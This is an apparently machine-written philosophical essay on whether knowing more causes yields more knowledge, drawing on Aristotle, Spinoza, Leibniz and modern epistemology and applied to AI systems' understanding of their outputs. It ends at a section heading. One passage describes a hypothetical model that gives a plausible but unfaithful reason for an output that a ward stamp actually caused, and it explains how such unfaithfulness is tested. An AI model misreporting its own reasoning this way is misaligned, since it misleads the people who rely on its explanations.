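# Whether fuller causal accounts give fuller knowledge, and how much causal structure an AI system needs to understand its outputs

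## The question and the causal terms it needs

Philosophers have long tied knowing a thing to knowing its causes. For Aristotle, the highest grade of knowledge, *episteme*, required grasping a thing's cause as well as having the truth about it. Partly for that reason, several scholars now prefer to translate the word as "understanding", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). A stronger claim is that we know a thing better the more completely we can state its causes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this claim a practical use. AI systems now produce many correct statements about diseases, machines and court cases, and people disagree about how much of the causal structure behind those statements a system must represent before it counts as understanding them.

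In a simple medical example, exposure to a germ causes infection, and infection causes fever. Before anyone takes a patient's temperature, three AI systems output the same true statement, "this patient will have a fever". The signs system links fever only with outward signs such as a flushed face and sweating. The infection system represents that infection causes fever, but not what causes infection. The chain system represents the whole sequence from exposure through infection to fever. Which of them understands the statement?

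The answer seems to be no for the signs system and yes for the chain system. The infection system is the hard case because it can answer only some what-if questions. It has the information to tell a nurse what would happen if a drug cleared the infection, but only the chain system has the information to say whether the patient would be well after a week at home, away from the germ. These questions matter because many philosophers separate knowing why, which is having the true answer ("because of an infection"), from understanding why, which takes a good enough grasp of how the cause works to answer related what-if questions.

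The choice matters to anyone who relies on such systems. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling case, gets an intriguing diagnosis and must decide how far to trust it. A high score on a medical test helps her less than one might expect, because a model can get that score through shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient. She also cannot just check how the model did on similar cases, because the cause of the disease determines which cases are similar, and she is still trying to find that cause.

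This topic involves three questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others. The first, which people argued about long before there were computers, is whether anyone's knowledge of anything grows as the causal account becomes more complete. The second is how causal explanation can apply to a trained system, since somebody would have to find "infection" among its numbers. The third is whether the proximate causes are enough, so that the infection system understands its statement without the germ. Someone could hold that every further cause adds to knowledge and still think the infection system has some understanding, though less than the chain system. It is also possible to hold that the infection is the only cause needed but doubt that any existing AI system represents infection as a cause.

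### Two things a system might understand

The phrase "understand its outputs" is ambiguous. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting every question of this sort in the form "Does S understand T?" and specifying the system S and the target T. For the fever statement, T might be the subject matter (germs, infections, body temperature, this patient) or the system's own processing, meaning how and why it produced those words.

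A system can have correct causal information about its subject and still explain its own output wrongly. Suppose the chain system has correct information about germs, but this time it produced its statement because the patient's notes carried the stamp of a ward where nearly everyone has a fever. If the nurse asks why, it outputs "because the patient has an infection". That may be right about the patient, but it is wrong about the output, which the stamp caused. A faithful explanation, one that names what in fact produced the output, would mention the stamp. Conversely, a program with a dozen hand-written rules can print a faithful log of the rule that fired, even though it contains almost nothing about disease.

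*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that language models explain their outputs as people explain their remarks, by giving reasons that make sense of the content. People don't report on their neurons when they do this, and neither people nor models have transparent access to their own mechanisms. The parallel is a fair warning against holding machines to a standard that people fail, but it doesn't solve the ward stamp problem, because reasons can be good and still have played no part in producing the answer.

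Some philosophers would reject the subject-matter question as it stands. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the view that words have meaning only if someone produces them with an intention to communicate, and that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs are, strictly speaking, meaningless. On this view, nobody can understand those outputs if understanding requires a reader's interpretation to match one the words already have. If it requires less, people can understand them, but the meaning they find is only ersatz. Even if this view is right, one could still ask whether a system represents what causes fever, and the same question would arise for a machine that selects drugs and never produces text. For language models, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also warns against confusing whether a model understands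 human language with whether its grasp of language brings with it an understanding of the world. The second question needs its own evidence.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes the understanding people gain by using a model from understanding in the model itself. A doctor might learn a good deal about a patient from the signs system, and that understanding would be the doctor's.

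### Causal graphs and interventions

To say how much of a causal chain a system represents, one needs some terms from causal modelling, a field that goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright's statistical work in the 1920s. Its basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. With one of the outward signs added, the fever case looks like this:

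exposure → infection → fever → flushed face

Each variable here takes the value yes or no. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are all its causes, direct or indirect. Fever has one parent, infection, and two ancestors, infection and exposure. A flushed face is neither, because it is an effect of fever. Infection is the proximate cause of fever because no other represented cause lies between them, and exposure is a distal cause because it acts on fever only through infection.

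An arrow means that the cause makes some difference to the effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. The arrows can be correct even if many exposed people never become infected and heatstroke also raises temperatures. Leaving out a direct arrow from exposure to fever amounts to claiming that exposure affects fever only through infection.

The graph is causal, and more than a summary of which variables go together, because of how it handles interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving everything else to run as before. It is written do(X = x) and shown on the graph by erasing the arrows that point into X. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe their whole field as the study of what follows from interventions.

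Observing a value and setting it can lead to different conclusions. A nurse who sees a flushed face has reason to think a fever is more likely. If the nurse paints the face red, written do(flushed face = yes), the chance of fever doesn't change. The signs system cannot represent that difference. Pearl illustrates it with a garden sprinkler in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Causality*. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who has just turned it on cannot make that inference.

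The arithmetic is short. Leave out the flushed face, and write e, i and f for exposure, infection and fever. The graph lets one compute the probability of any combination of the three as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(e, i, f) = P(e) × P(i | e) × P(f | i)

Suppose somebody observes that the patient is infected. Exposure becomes more likely, and the probabilities for the other two variables are

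P(e, f | i = yes) = P(e | i = yes) × P(f | i = yes)

Now suppose that an experimenter brings the infection about by some route that bypasses ordinary exposure. This removes the factor P(i | e), since exposure no longer has any say in the matter, and what remains is

P(e, f | do(i = yes)) = P(e) × P(f | i = yes)

Only the conclusion about exposure has changed. The conclusion about fever is the same because the factor P(f | i = yes) appears in both lines. If the graph is right, a system that has learned only how often infection and fever occur together will also predict correctly what happens to fever when someone induces or cures an infection. Once the infection is known, knowing about exposure as well would not improve the prediction, so infection is said to screen off exposure from fever. But if the graph omits a variable that affects both infection and fever, the probability of fever when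 infection is observed will differ from its probability when infection is set. Age could be such a variable, since old age makes many infections more likely and tends to blunt fevers.

In general, one cannot infer the graph from patient records, however many there are. Pearl stresses that the effects of interventions do not follow from a joint distribution (the full table of how often each combination of values occurs), even when the table is complete. In the fever case, reversing both arrows, so that fever causes infection and infection causes exposure, gives a graph that fits exactly the same tables. But the two graphs imply different treatment effects, because on the reversed graph a drug that lowered the temperature would also affect the infection. Choosing between them requires an experiment or outside knowledge, such as which event came first.

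Whether a cause is proximate, or direct, depends on which variables the model includes. A physiologist would add steps between infection and fever. Infection sets off signals from immune cells, these raise the temperature that the brain tries to maintain, and the body warms up to match. On the physiologist's graph, infection is still an ancestor of fever, but no longer a parent. An epidemiologist who records only contacts and fevers has a graph in which exposure is the direct cause. These graphs are all correct, though they differ in how many steps they include. Whether keeping the patient away from the germ would prevent the fever is a matter of fact, and the answer is the same on any of these graphs that contains both exposure and fever.

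Criticizing a system for representing "only the proximate causes" therefore makes sense only once the variables are specified. To the physiologist, the infection system omits the proximate cause altogether. The chain system is also incomplete because it doesn't include where the germ came from, but every causal account has to stop somewhere.

### What a trained network is

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on example data with the desired outputs and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Engineers then check the network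 on test data not used in training. A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Training improves the network's predictions of the next token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "this patient will have a", the token "fever" might get a high probability and "piano" a tiny one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually add further rounds of training, some based on people's ratings of the answers, and they train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

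Nobody in this process writes down a rule that infection causes fever, but the network could still come to represent one. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that little can be inferred from the training objective about how a network meets it. A model that completes the fever sentence correctly could therefore work like the signs system, the infection system or the chain system, or like different ones for different patients. The limit on what anyone can learn from a table of patient records doesn't settle the matter either, because text is a much richer source than such a table. It includes reports of experiments and many sentences that state what causes what.

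### What could count as evidence

We have to decide what understanding is before we can decide what counts as evidence of it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two invented systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's physics, d = ½gt², and ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. A scientist who thinks understanding is good performance on that test will rank LOOK-UP higher. A colleague who thinks it is having the right internal structure will choose EQUATION and treat the scores as indirect evidence at best. The two could agree on every fact about the systems and still rank them differently. A wider test would narrow the gap in scores, because EQUATION can handle times missing from the table, but the scientists would still disagree about what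 understanding is.

Philosophical argument can show what a standard of understanding implies, and whether those implications are absurd in familiar cases, but it can't show what a particular network contains. Experiments can show how much causal detail people have in mind and how much they expect from others. These findings guard against demanding of machines what no human could supply, but they don't show whether the ordinary human standard is a good one.

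A mathematical proof can show that no system, whatever it is built from, could perform in a certain way without certain causal information. But the proof applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, the theorems in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assume that the agent's decision does not influence its environment, so they can apply to predicting a fever but not to treating one.

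The easiest way to test an actual model is to ask it questions. Well-chosen questions can distinguish the three systems: a patient whose face is red from an hour beside a stove will mislead the signs system, and the infection system will fail on questions about avoiding the germ. But the model's training text may have included the same question or one much like it, which limits such tests. Researchers can also look inside the network for a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as infection. A pattern that appears whenever the text mentions infection might still be a by-product with no effect on the output. To find out, researchers can suppress it, which applies the do-operation to the network instead of the patient. If the prediction of fever drops, the pattern helps to cause the output.

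Tests of whether a model can explain its own outputs use the same logic. An experimenter adds the ward stamp to a patient's notes or removes it, sees whether the prediction changes, and checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the stamp. If the prediction changes but the reasons don't mention the stamp, the explanation is unfaithful, though the model may still have everything right about fever.

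## The argument that a complete causal definition gives fuller knowledge

The oldest case for measuring knowledge by causes is an argument about definitions. To know a thing fully, we must know what it is, and if it has a cause, we cannot separate what it is from why it is. A causal definition, which describes how the thing comes about, therefore gives us more knowledge than a nominal definition, which only lists features that distinguish it from other things. A definition that included all the causes would give us the most knowledge. Aristotle built the first half of this argument in *Posterior Analytics* in the fourth century BC. Philosophers from medieval Persia to seventeenth-century Holland extended it. Their reasons differ enough that some fail where others hold.

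### Knowing that and knowing why

Aristotle held that a person has *episteme*, often translated as "scientific knowledge", only when she grasps the cause of a fact and knows that the fact could not be otherwise. She gets such knowledge through a demonstration, which is a syllogism whose premises give the reason the conclusion holds. A syllogism is an argument in which two premises share a "middle term" that links the subject of the conclusion to its predicate.

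A sound argument can fail that last condition. Aristotle takes the planets, which shine steadily while the stars twinkle, and compares two arguments:

- What does not twinkle is near; the planets do not twinkle; so the planets are near.
- What is near does not twinkle; the planets are near; so the planets do not twinkle.

The first argument proves that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle, but that fact doesn't cause them to be near. In the second, the middle term, nearness, is the cause, so anyone who follows the argument knows why the planets shine steadily. Similarly, in the fever example, the flushed face is evidence of the fever and the infection is its cause.

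Nearness and steady light always go together in this example, so logic alone cannot settle which explains the other, but an intervention can. An astronaut above the atmosphere sees a star shine steadily, even though the star is no nearer. Astronomers would also add to the explanation that a near planet appears as a small disc instead of a point, so the flicker produced by moving air averages out across the disc.

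Aristotle also warns against explaining things by causes that are too remote. He holds that someone who doesn't know the proximate cause knows the fact but not the reason. As an example of a far-fetched explanation, he cites the legendary sage Anacharsis, who said that the Scythians have no flute-players because they have no vines. The missing steps are presumably that without vines there is no wine, and without wine there are no parties at which people play flutes. The lack of vines may well be a cause, but someone who knows only about the vines cannot see what they have to do with flutes. So Aristotle, in the founding text of this tradition, ranks knowing only the proximate cause above knowing only a distal one.

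### Putting the cause into the definition

Definitions matter to this argument because, for Aristotle, "what is it?" and "why is it?" have the same answer. A lunar eclipse is the moon's loss of light when the earth blocks the sun, and that blocking is also why the moon goes dark. Suppose someone notices that the full moon casts no shadows, although nothing visible is in the way. Aristotle points out that he can prove there is an eclipse and still not know what an eclipse is, since he can't tell whether the earth has blocked the light or the moon has turned round or gone out.

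Aristotle discusses thunder in more detail. Suppose thunder comes from fire going out in a cloud. The demonstration is then that fire goes out in the cloud, fire makes a noise when it goes out, and therefore there is a noise in the cloud. Rearranging these steps gives a definition of thunder as the noise of fire going out in the clouds. The conclusion alone gives a shorter definition, "noise in the clouds". Aristotle counts both as definitions, but only the longer one includes the reason for the noise.

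The idea of a more complete definition depends on Aristotle's next remark, that if the quenching has a further cause, that cause will be another partial definition of thunder. He gives no example, but suppose the fire goes out because the cloud is wet. "The noise of fire being quenched by moisture in the clouds" then contains everything in the earlier definition and also explains why the fire goes out. Definitions can therefore be more or less complete, and each cause adds a part.

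The thunder example also shows that a causal definition can be wrong in more ways than a simple description because it contains more, though Aristotle did not draw this lesson. His explanation of thunder is false, and he rejected it himself in his *Meteorology*. Lightning heats the air along its path so quickly that the air expands in a shock wave, which we hear as thunder. This correction refutes the causal definition but leaves "noise in the clouds" more or less intact. The argument therefore has to be restricted to causal definitions that are true and that the knower has good grounds for believing.

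The Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna (980–1037) held in his writing on medicine that our knowledge of anything that has causes is incomplete until we know it through them. He named four kinds of cause: material, efficient, formal and final. For a house, these would be the bricks, the builders' work, the plan, and the protection of the owner's goods. Aristotle, whose list was slightly different, had argued that a cause of any of the four kinds can be the middle term of a proof. Since the middle term goes into the definition, all four kinds can enter definitions.

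The link to certainty comes from Avicenna's logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Sina's Logic* (2018), he thought a person is certain of something only if she justifiably believes both that it is so and that it cannot be otherwise. A farmer who has watched his vines lose their leaves every autumn has the first belief. To get the second, he needs the cause, which on the theory of the time was that vines have broad leaves and broad-leaved plants shed them. A proof that something is so, without the reason why, gives certainty only when the attribute follows directly from the thing's essence, with no intermediate cause to find.

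Strobino explains in *Avicenna on the Indemonstrability of Definition* that Avicenna also graded definitions by completeness. A description identifies a thing by its accidental features, while a definition uses its essential features and is complete only if it includes all of them.

The certainty argument depends on the assumption that causes necessitate their effects. If an infection usually but not always causes a fever, someone who knows of the infection can explain the fever when it comes, but could not have been certain that it would.

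### Two definitions of a circle

In *De Corpore* (1655), Thomas Hobbes described philosophy as knowledge of effects from their causes or generation, and he required the definition of anything that has a cause to include how it comes about. Under this rule, a circle is the figure that a straight line makes when it rotates around one of its ends. Philosophers call this a generative definition. Mathematicians had used such definitions long before Hobbes, as when Euclid defined the sphere by rotating a semicircle, but Hobbes thought the reason for using them extended beyond mathematics.

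Spinoza used nearly the same example in *On the Improvement of Understanding*, an unfinished treatise from a few years later. He held that the definition of a created thing must include its proximate cause and allow all the thing's properties to be deduced. He therefore preferred to define a circle as the figure described by a line with one end fixed and the other moving. It follows that the radii are equal, since each is the same line in a different position. Spinoza objected that the usual definition, a figure in which all lines from the centre to the circumference are equal, gives only this one property and leaves out the circle's essence. Both requirements rested on his general thesis that to know an effect is nothing other than to know its cause more perfectly.

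Meshelski (2011), in *Two Kinds of Definitions in Spinoza's Ethics*, recounts an objection from Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician who corresponded with Spinoza. Tschirnhaus objected that one can express the adequate idea of a circle in infinitely many ways and deduce everything else about the circle from each of them. Some of these ways merely make the deductions easier than others do.

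A little algebra bears him out. Put the centre at the origin and let the moving line have length r. After turning through an angle t, its free end is at

x = r cos t, y = r sin t

Squaring and adding gives x² + y² = r², which is the equal-radius definition. Now take a definition that mentions neither a centre nor a motion: the points from which the segment between (−r, 0) and (r, 0) spans a right angle, together with the segment's two ends. The condition for a right angle is

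(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0

which is the same equation again. Whatever follows from one of these definitions follows from the others, so Spinoza's second demand cannot single out the generative one. He replied only that he followed the rule of looking for the efficient cause, and Meshelski finds that he never gives a good reason for insisting on it.

### What the cause proves

The moving-line definition does have the advantage of proving that a circle can exist. Aristotle had noticed that the equal-distance formula does not prove this, and remarked that one might as well call it the definition of mountain copper, a half-legendary metal. Chiba (2008), in *Aristotle's Theory of Definition in Posterior Analytics B.10*, reads him as holding that any proper definition presupposes a proof that the thing exists. Nobody can know what a goat-stag is, even if they know what the word means, because goat-stags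 don't exist.

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), Leibniz built this point into a scale of knowledge. (The terms used here are the usual English ones. Jonathan Bennett's 2004 translation has "dim" for "obscure", "vivid" for "clear" and "clear" for "distinct".) Knowledge is obscure when it isn't enough to recognise the thing again, as when someone remembers seeing a flower but can't pick it out from the flowers beside it. Clear knowledge is enough to recognise the thing, but it is confused if the knower can't list the marks she recognises it by. A shopper who can tell gold from brass at a glance, but can't say how, has clear but confused knowledge of gold.

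For Leibniz, knowledge of a thing is distinct when one can list the marks by which one recognises it. An assayer, who tests metals, can do this for gold by giving its weight, its colour and what acids do to it. Such a list is a nominal definition. His knowledge is still inadequate if he cannot also list the marks by which he recognises heaviness or yellow. It would be adequate if he continued the analysis until nothing was left to analyse. Leibniz did not know whether people have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought that our knowledge of numbers comes close.

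He also distinguished symbolic from intuitive knowledge. When we think of a polygon with a thousand equal sides, we use the words "thousand" and "side" in place of the ideas, so our thinking is symbolic, or blind. Thinking is intuitive to the extent that we hold all the parts of a concept in mind at once. Knowledge that was both adequate and intuitive would be perfect.

A person can know as much as the assayer does without knowing any causes. Leibniz added causes to his account because blind thinking can hide a contradiction. We understand the phrase "the fastest motion", and we may believe we have an idea of it. But if a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one spoke were extended beyond the rim, the end of that spoke would move faster than a nail on the rim. The nail's motion would then be both the fastest and not the fastest.

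To guard against such cases, Leibniz asked for real definitions, which show that the thing defined is possible. A causal definition does this if each step in producing the thing is possible and the steps are compatible, because carrying them out would then produce it. For example, anyone can trace a circle by fixing one end of a rod and swinging the other, so the notion of a circle contains no contradiction. Hobbes had argued that truths are arbitrary because they depend on definitions that people make up. Leibniz replied that people choose their words but not which notions are compatible.

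This is the best reason in the tradition for preferring causal definitions, but it applies less widely than it seems to. As Leibniz acknowledged, experience also proves possibility, since whatever exists is possible. Anyone who has held gold knows that it is possible, even without knowing where it comes from. The wheel example shows another limit. Physicists have since found that there is a greatest speed, the speed of light. No wheel's rim can reach it, so nobody can carry out the step with the longer spoke. The apparent contradiction in the notion of a fastest motion came from a mistaken assumption about nature, and any argument from what we could produce can fail in the same way if we are wrong about what can happen.

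### The endless series of causes

Leibniz held that a perfect analysis would reduce our notions to ones that cannot be analysed further. He identified these with the attributes of God, and so with the first causes and the ultimate reason for things. He declined to say whether people can complete such an analysis. He added that we are mostly content to learn from experience that certain notions are possible and to build others from them.

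Spinoza's *Ethics*, which appeared in 1677, makes the problem more acute. Its fourth axiom states that cognition of an effect depends on, and involves, cognition of its cause. ("Cognition" is broader than "knowledge" because it includes confused ideas.) His earlier rule for definitions had required only the proximate cause. The axiom requires more, because the cause is itself the effect of something. Write C(x) for cognition of x, and let e have the cause c₁, which has the cause c₂, and so on. Then

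C(e) requires C(c₁), C(c₁) requires C(c₂), C(c₂) requires C(c₃), ...

and cognition of e requires cognition of every member of the series. Spinoza also held that the series of finite causes has no beginning. It would seem to follow that nobody has ever had cognition of any finite thing.

Morrison (2014), in *Restricting Spinoza's Causal Axiom*, uses Mount Washington to illustrate how implausible this is. A glacier shaped the mountain, but people saw and remembered that shape for thousands of years without thinking of glaciers, let alone what produced the glacier.

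Some interpreters, including the French historian Martial Gueroult, take the axiom to cover only adequate cognition, the best kind. That would make it a version of the familiar view that science requires knowledge of causes. Margaret Wilson objected that Spinoza also applies the axiom to confused sensory ideas. The restriction also doesn't remove the regress by itself, because adequate knowledge of a finite thing would still require knowing an infinite series of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) quotes Bennett calling this requirement "stratospherically high".

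Morrison's alternative is to restrict the axiom to immanent causes. A cause is immanent if its effect exists in it, as a dent exists in a car door, and transitive if its effect exists in something else. The glacier is a transitive cause of the mountain's shape. The mountain is an immanent cause of its shape, which it keeps against rain and hooves. God is also an immanent cause, since Spinoza thought everything exists in God. Under this restriction, a hiker can think about the shape without thinking about ice. Morrison thinks either restriction is better than none but is unsure which is right.

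The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Wilson, gives another solution, which is to explain a thing's essence through God as the universal cause and leave aside the finite history that produced it. Spinoza's early treatise supports this. He wrote there that people could never follow the series of particular changeable things, and don't need to, because it would tell them only about a thing's relations and circumstances. He thought they should look for its inmost essence in "fixed and eternal things" and their laws. So although his axiom seems to call for every cause, he did not think that tracing the mountain's history back past the glacier would tell us more about what the mountain is.

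Aristotle stopped the regress at first premises, which have no further reason behind them and are known without demonstration. But no fact about nature is known for certain to have no further explanation, and many facts in physics that once looked basic turned out not to be.

It is simpler to drop the demand for a complete causal account and claim only that a fuller account gives fuller knowledge. Nobody can finish an endless series of causes, but someone who knows three steps may still know more than someone who knows two.

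### From mathematics to nature

Most of the successful examples so far come from geometry. Hobbes's explanation was that we draw the figures ourselves and so know their causes. He argued that because we did not make the natural world, reasoning back from effects teaches us only how they could have come about. Robert Grosseteste, an English bishop who wrote a commentary on Aristotle around 1230, had also ranked mathematical demonstrations above natural ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Demonstration*. He thought that even the real definition of a substance does not reveal what it can cause. To learn that scammony, a plant used as a purgative, draws out red bile, one has to give it when every other cause of purging is absent and see what happens, which is close to a modern controlled experiment.

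Natural things also change, whereas scientific knowledge was supposed to concern what cannot be otherwise. Mendelsohn, writing on Aristotle, answers that we know only those facts about changeable things that stay true because of the things' essences. Grosseteste's example was the lunar eclipse. The moon is rarely eclipsed, but it is always true that if the earth comes between the sun and the moon, and nothing interferes, an eclipse follows.

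John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) contains the most damaging reply. Locke distinguished a thing's nominal essence, which is our general idea of it, from its real essence, which Meshelski summarises as its physical constitution. For a triangle the two are the same, because the idea of three lines enclosing a space is also the source of the triangle's other properties. For gold they differ, because our idea is of something yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible, while these qualities depend on an arrangement of minute parts that nobody in Locke's day had observed. Locke could therefore accept that anyone who knew the real essence of gold could deduce its properties, but he denied that people know the real essences of substances, so they could not use this ideal.

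Locke was right about his own century, but chemists and physicists have since discovered much of what he thought was hidden. A gold atom has 79 protons, and physicists can work out from the behavior of its electrons why the metal is yellow and why most acids don't react with it. That is close to what Spinoza wanted from a definition, but it doesn't explain how gold came about. Astronomers think that much of the world's gold formed in collisions between neutron stars. Knowing this origin would also explain why there is any gold here, though gold made in a particle accelerator would be just as yellow.

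A claim about comparisons survives these objections. Suppose two people have true and well-founded causal accounts of the same thing, and the second account contains all of the first plus a further cause and the steps connecting it to the effect. The second person can answer every question about why the thing is so that the first can, and at least one more.

Aristotle mentions in passing that doctors know round wounds heal slowly. A doctor who also knows that wounds heal from the edge has a reason to measure the edge. If she also knows that a circle has the shortest edge for its area, she can explain why round wounds heal slowly and predict how other shapes will heal. A round wound of 4 square centimetres has an edge of about 7 centimetres, while a slit of the same area, half a centimetre wide, has an edge of 17 centimetres, so she would expect the slit to heal faster. Each addition to her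 knowledge lets her answer a question she could not answer before, without her having to reach a first cause.

This falls short of the old claim, because someone could object that a person who learns what fed the glacier knows more about glaciers but doesn't know the mountain's shape any better. Spinoza's thesis that to know an effect is to know its cause more perfectly would rule this out, but he gave little argument for it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether knowledge of a single fact can come in degrees.

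## Whether knowledge has degrees or only understanding does

A taxi driver knows Paris better than a tourist does, and an assayer knows gold better than a shopper does. Leibniz's grades also ranked knowledge of a thing. The modern dispute is about knowledge of a fact, for example, that a patient has a fever. Many philosophers hold that a person either knows a fact or doesn't, and that no one who knows it can know it better than someone else who does. If they are right, a doctor who learns what caused the fever doesn't improve her knowledge that the patient has one. Jonathan Kvanvig and Alison Hills, among others, say she improves her understanding instead. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, reports that almost everyone accepts that understanding has degrees, but that whether knowledge does is still disputed.

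Those who deny that knowledge of a fact has degrees can still explain the taxi driver case by saying that the driver knows more facts about Paris. On that reading, the old claim about causes is true but rather thin, because it means only that someone who learns a further cause knows one more fact.

### Whether knowing a fact is all or nothing

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that knowledge is an absolute concept, like "flat" and "empty". A surface with bumps isn't flat, and once it has no bumps it can't become any flatter. We can still call real roads flat because some irregularities are too small to matter. Similarly, Dretske held that someone knows a fact when her evidence rules out every relevant alternative. If a nurse's ward has broken thermometers, she may have to rule out that hers is broken to know that a patient's temperature is 39 degrees, but she doesn't have to rule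 out that a demon is deceiving her. Once she has ruled out the relevant alternatives, a second reading may give her more justification but not more knowledge.

Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, objects that this threshold picture describes what knowledge would be like if it were absolute, but gives no reason to think it is. One could instead count the alternatives each nurse has ruled out and say the nurse who has ruled out more knows better. The fact that truth is all or nothing doesn't show that knowledge is absolute either. McGinn, in *Degrees of Knowledge*, points out that people believe true propositions more or less strongly, so truth doesn't stop belief from having degrees. Justification has degrees too. McGinn concludes that the concept of knowledge is all or nothing in its own right, which is hard to argue for except by looking at how people use the word.

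In 2005, Jason Stanley examined whether "know" behaves like verbs for states that have degrees. Such verbs usually go with "very much" in both positive and negative sentences. Hannah may regret very much that she is unemployed, or not regret it very much. "John knows very well that Bush is president" sounds natural, but "John doesn't know very well that Bush is president" does not. Stanley concluded that "very well" only adds emphasis in the first sentence, like "very much" in "2 is very much an even number".

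Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, collected sentences from newspapers and websites that don't fit this explanation. One says that a coach knows better than her players that women's basketball has come a long way. The writer doesn't seem to mean that the players are unaware of this, or that they know it just as well as she does. But Dutant's own explanation helps Stanley's side. A thesis counts as "written" only once somebody has finished it, and "well written" then measures the quality of the writing. Dutant suggests that "knows well" likewise applies only to people who already know, and measures how much evidence they have.

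If that is what "knowing better" means, distal causes may add nothing to it, because the proximate cause screens them off. A nurse who is certain of the infection can explain more once she learns how the patient caught the germ, but her prediction of a fever has exactly the support it had. (If she had doubts about the infection, news of the exposure would help, but only as a sign of infection.)

Hetherington's argument for degrees of knowledge doesn't rely on evidence at all. He asks how it is that he has two hands. He knows part of the answer, a surgeon would know more about the tendons and veins, and an evolutionary biologist would know other parts that he doesn't. So knowing how it is that something is so comes in degrees. He then connects this with knowing the fact. Anyone who knows that he has hands knows something of how it is that he has them, since the bare fact is the smallest part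 of the answer. Conversely, anyone who knows how it is that he has hands knows that he has them. Write K(p) for knowing the fact p, and H(p, d) for knowing to degree d how it is that p. Then

K(p) if and only if H(p, d) for some degree d

Hetherington infers that knowing a fact always involves knowing, to some degree, how it is so. On his view, ten years of studying anatomy would give him better knowledge of the same fact, that he has hands. If he is right, the old claim that fuller causal accounts give fuller knowledge holds even for single facts, because the evolution of hands is part of how he has them.

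The equivalence alone doesn't show that knowledge has degrees. A man is a father if and only if he has children, and fathers differ in how many they have, but a man with four children isn't more of a father than a man with one. Hetherington needs the further premise that the surgeon's knowledge of tendons is part of her knowledge that she has hands. His opponents will say it is separate knowledge of other facts. He can point to belief, which can be firm or hesitant, with the firmness belonging to the belief itself. He also argues that knowing who, knowing how and knowing why all have degrees, so a theory that treats knowing a fact in the same way is simpler. These points make his use of "knowledge" reasonable but don't show that the stricter use is mistaken. Both sides agree about what the surgeon has learned but disagree about whether to count it as one improved piece of knowledge or as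 several pieces.

### The child and the faulty wiring

The next distinction, between knowing why and understanding why, is more than verbal. Its standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard. In Grimm's version, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, a family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief answers that it was faulty wiring. Since the chief is a reliable source, the boy now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so he knows why it burned down. Pritchard holds that the boy still doesn't understand why, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire.

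Hills makes the same distinction by asking what a person can do with a reason. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how farm animals suffer, and that someone believes this only because a trustworthy authority told her. If a friend asks about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she may have no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six abilities that Hills requires for understanding why something is so. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, infer the fact from the reason and the reason from the fact, and make both inferences in a similar case. People have these abilities to different degrees, so on Hills's account understanding comes in degrees.

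Grimm answers that "knowing the cause" can mean two things. The boy might merely accept the chief's sentence and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might grasp how the fire depended on the wiring, and see that with sound wiring the house would still be standing. Grimm would then credit him with some understanding, though far less than the chief has. He compares the boy to a cook who understands that an onion is making his eyes water. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions can add that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would have none. Grimm argues that if the cook's ignorance of chemistry meant he understood nothing, the chemist's ignorance of some deeper physics might mean the same, and most everyday understanding would disappear.

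Grimm suspects that a boy who only accepts the sentence hasn't grasped the causal claim and so doesn't know the cause either. The boy may be repeating words without understanding them, or he may believe only that whatever the chief said is true. Pritchard's example would then fail, because the boy would have neither knowledge why nor understanding why.

Grimm likens grasping a cause to seeing that a sum could not come out otherwise. Pritchard objects to this comparison, arguing that we learn about causes from experience and not by reason alone. The objection does little to weaken Grimm's account of causes, since Grimm says it can stand without the comparison.

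A more serious worry is that Grimm asks so little of the boy. Anyone who knows what "because" means can infer from "the house burned down because of X" that without X it would probably not have burned down, whatever X is. The boy might manage that and still be unable to say whether turning off the electricity would have prevented the fire, or whether a leaking water pipe could have started one. Perhaps he then has a slight degree of understanding, but not enough to answer the questions the next owner of the house would want to ask.

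### Whether understanding is just more knowledge
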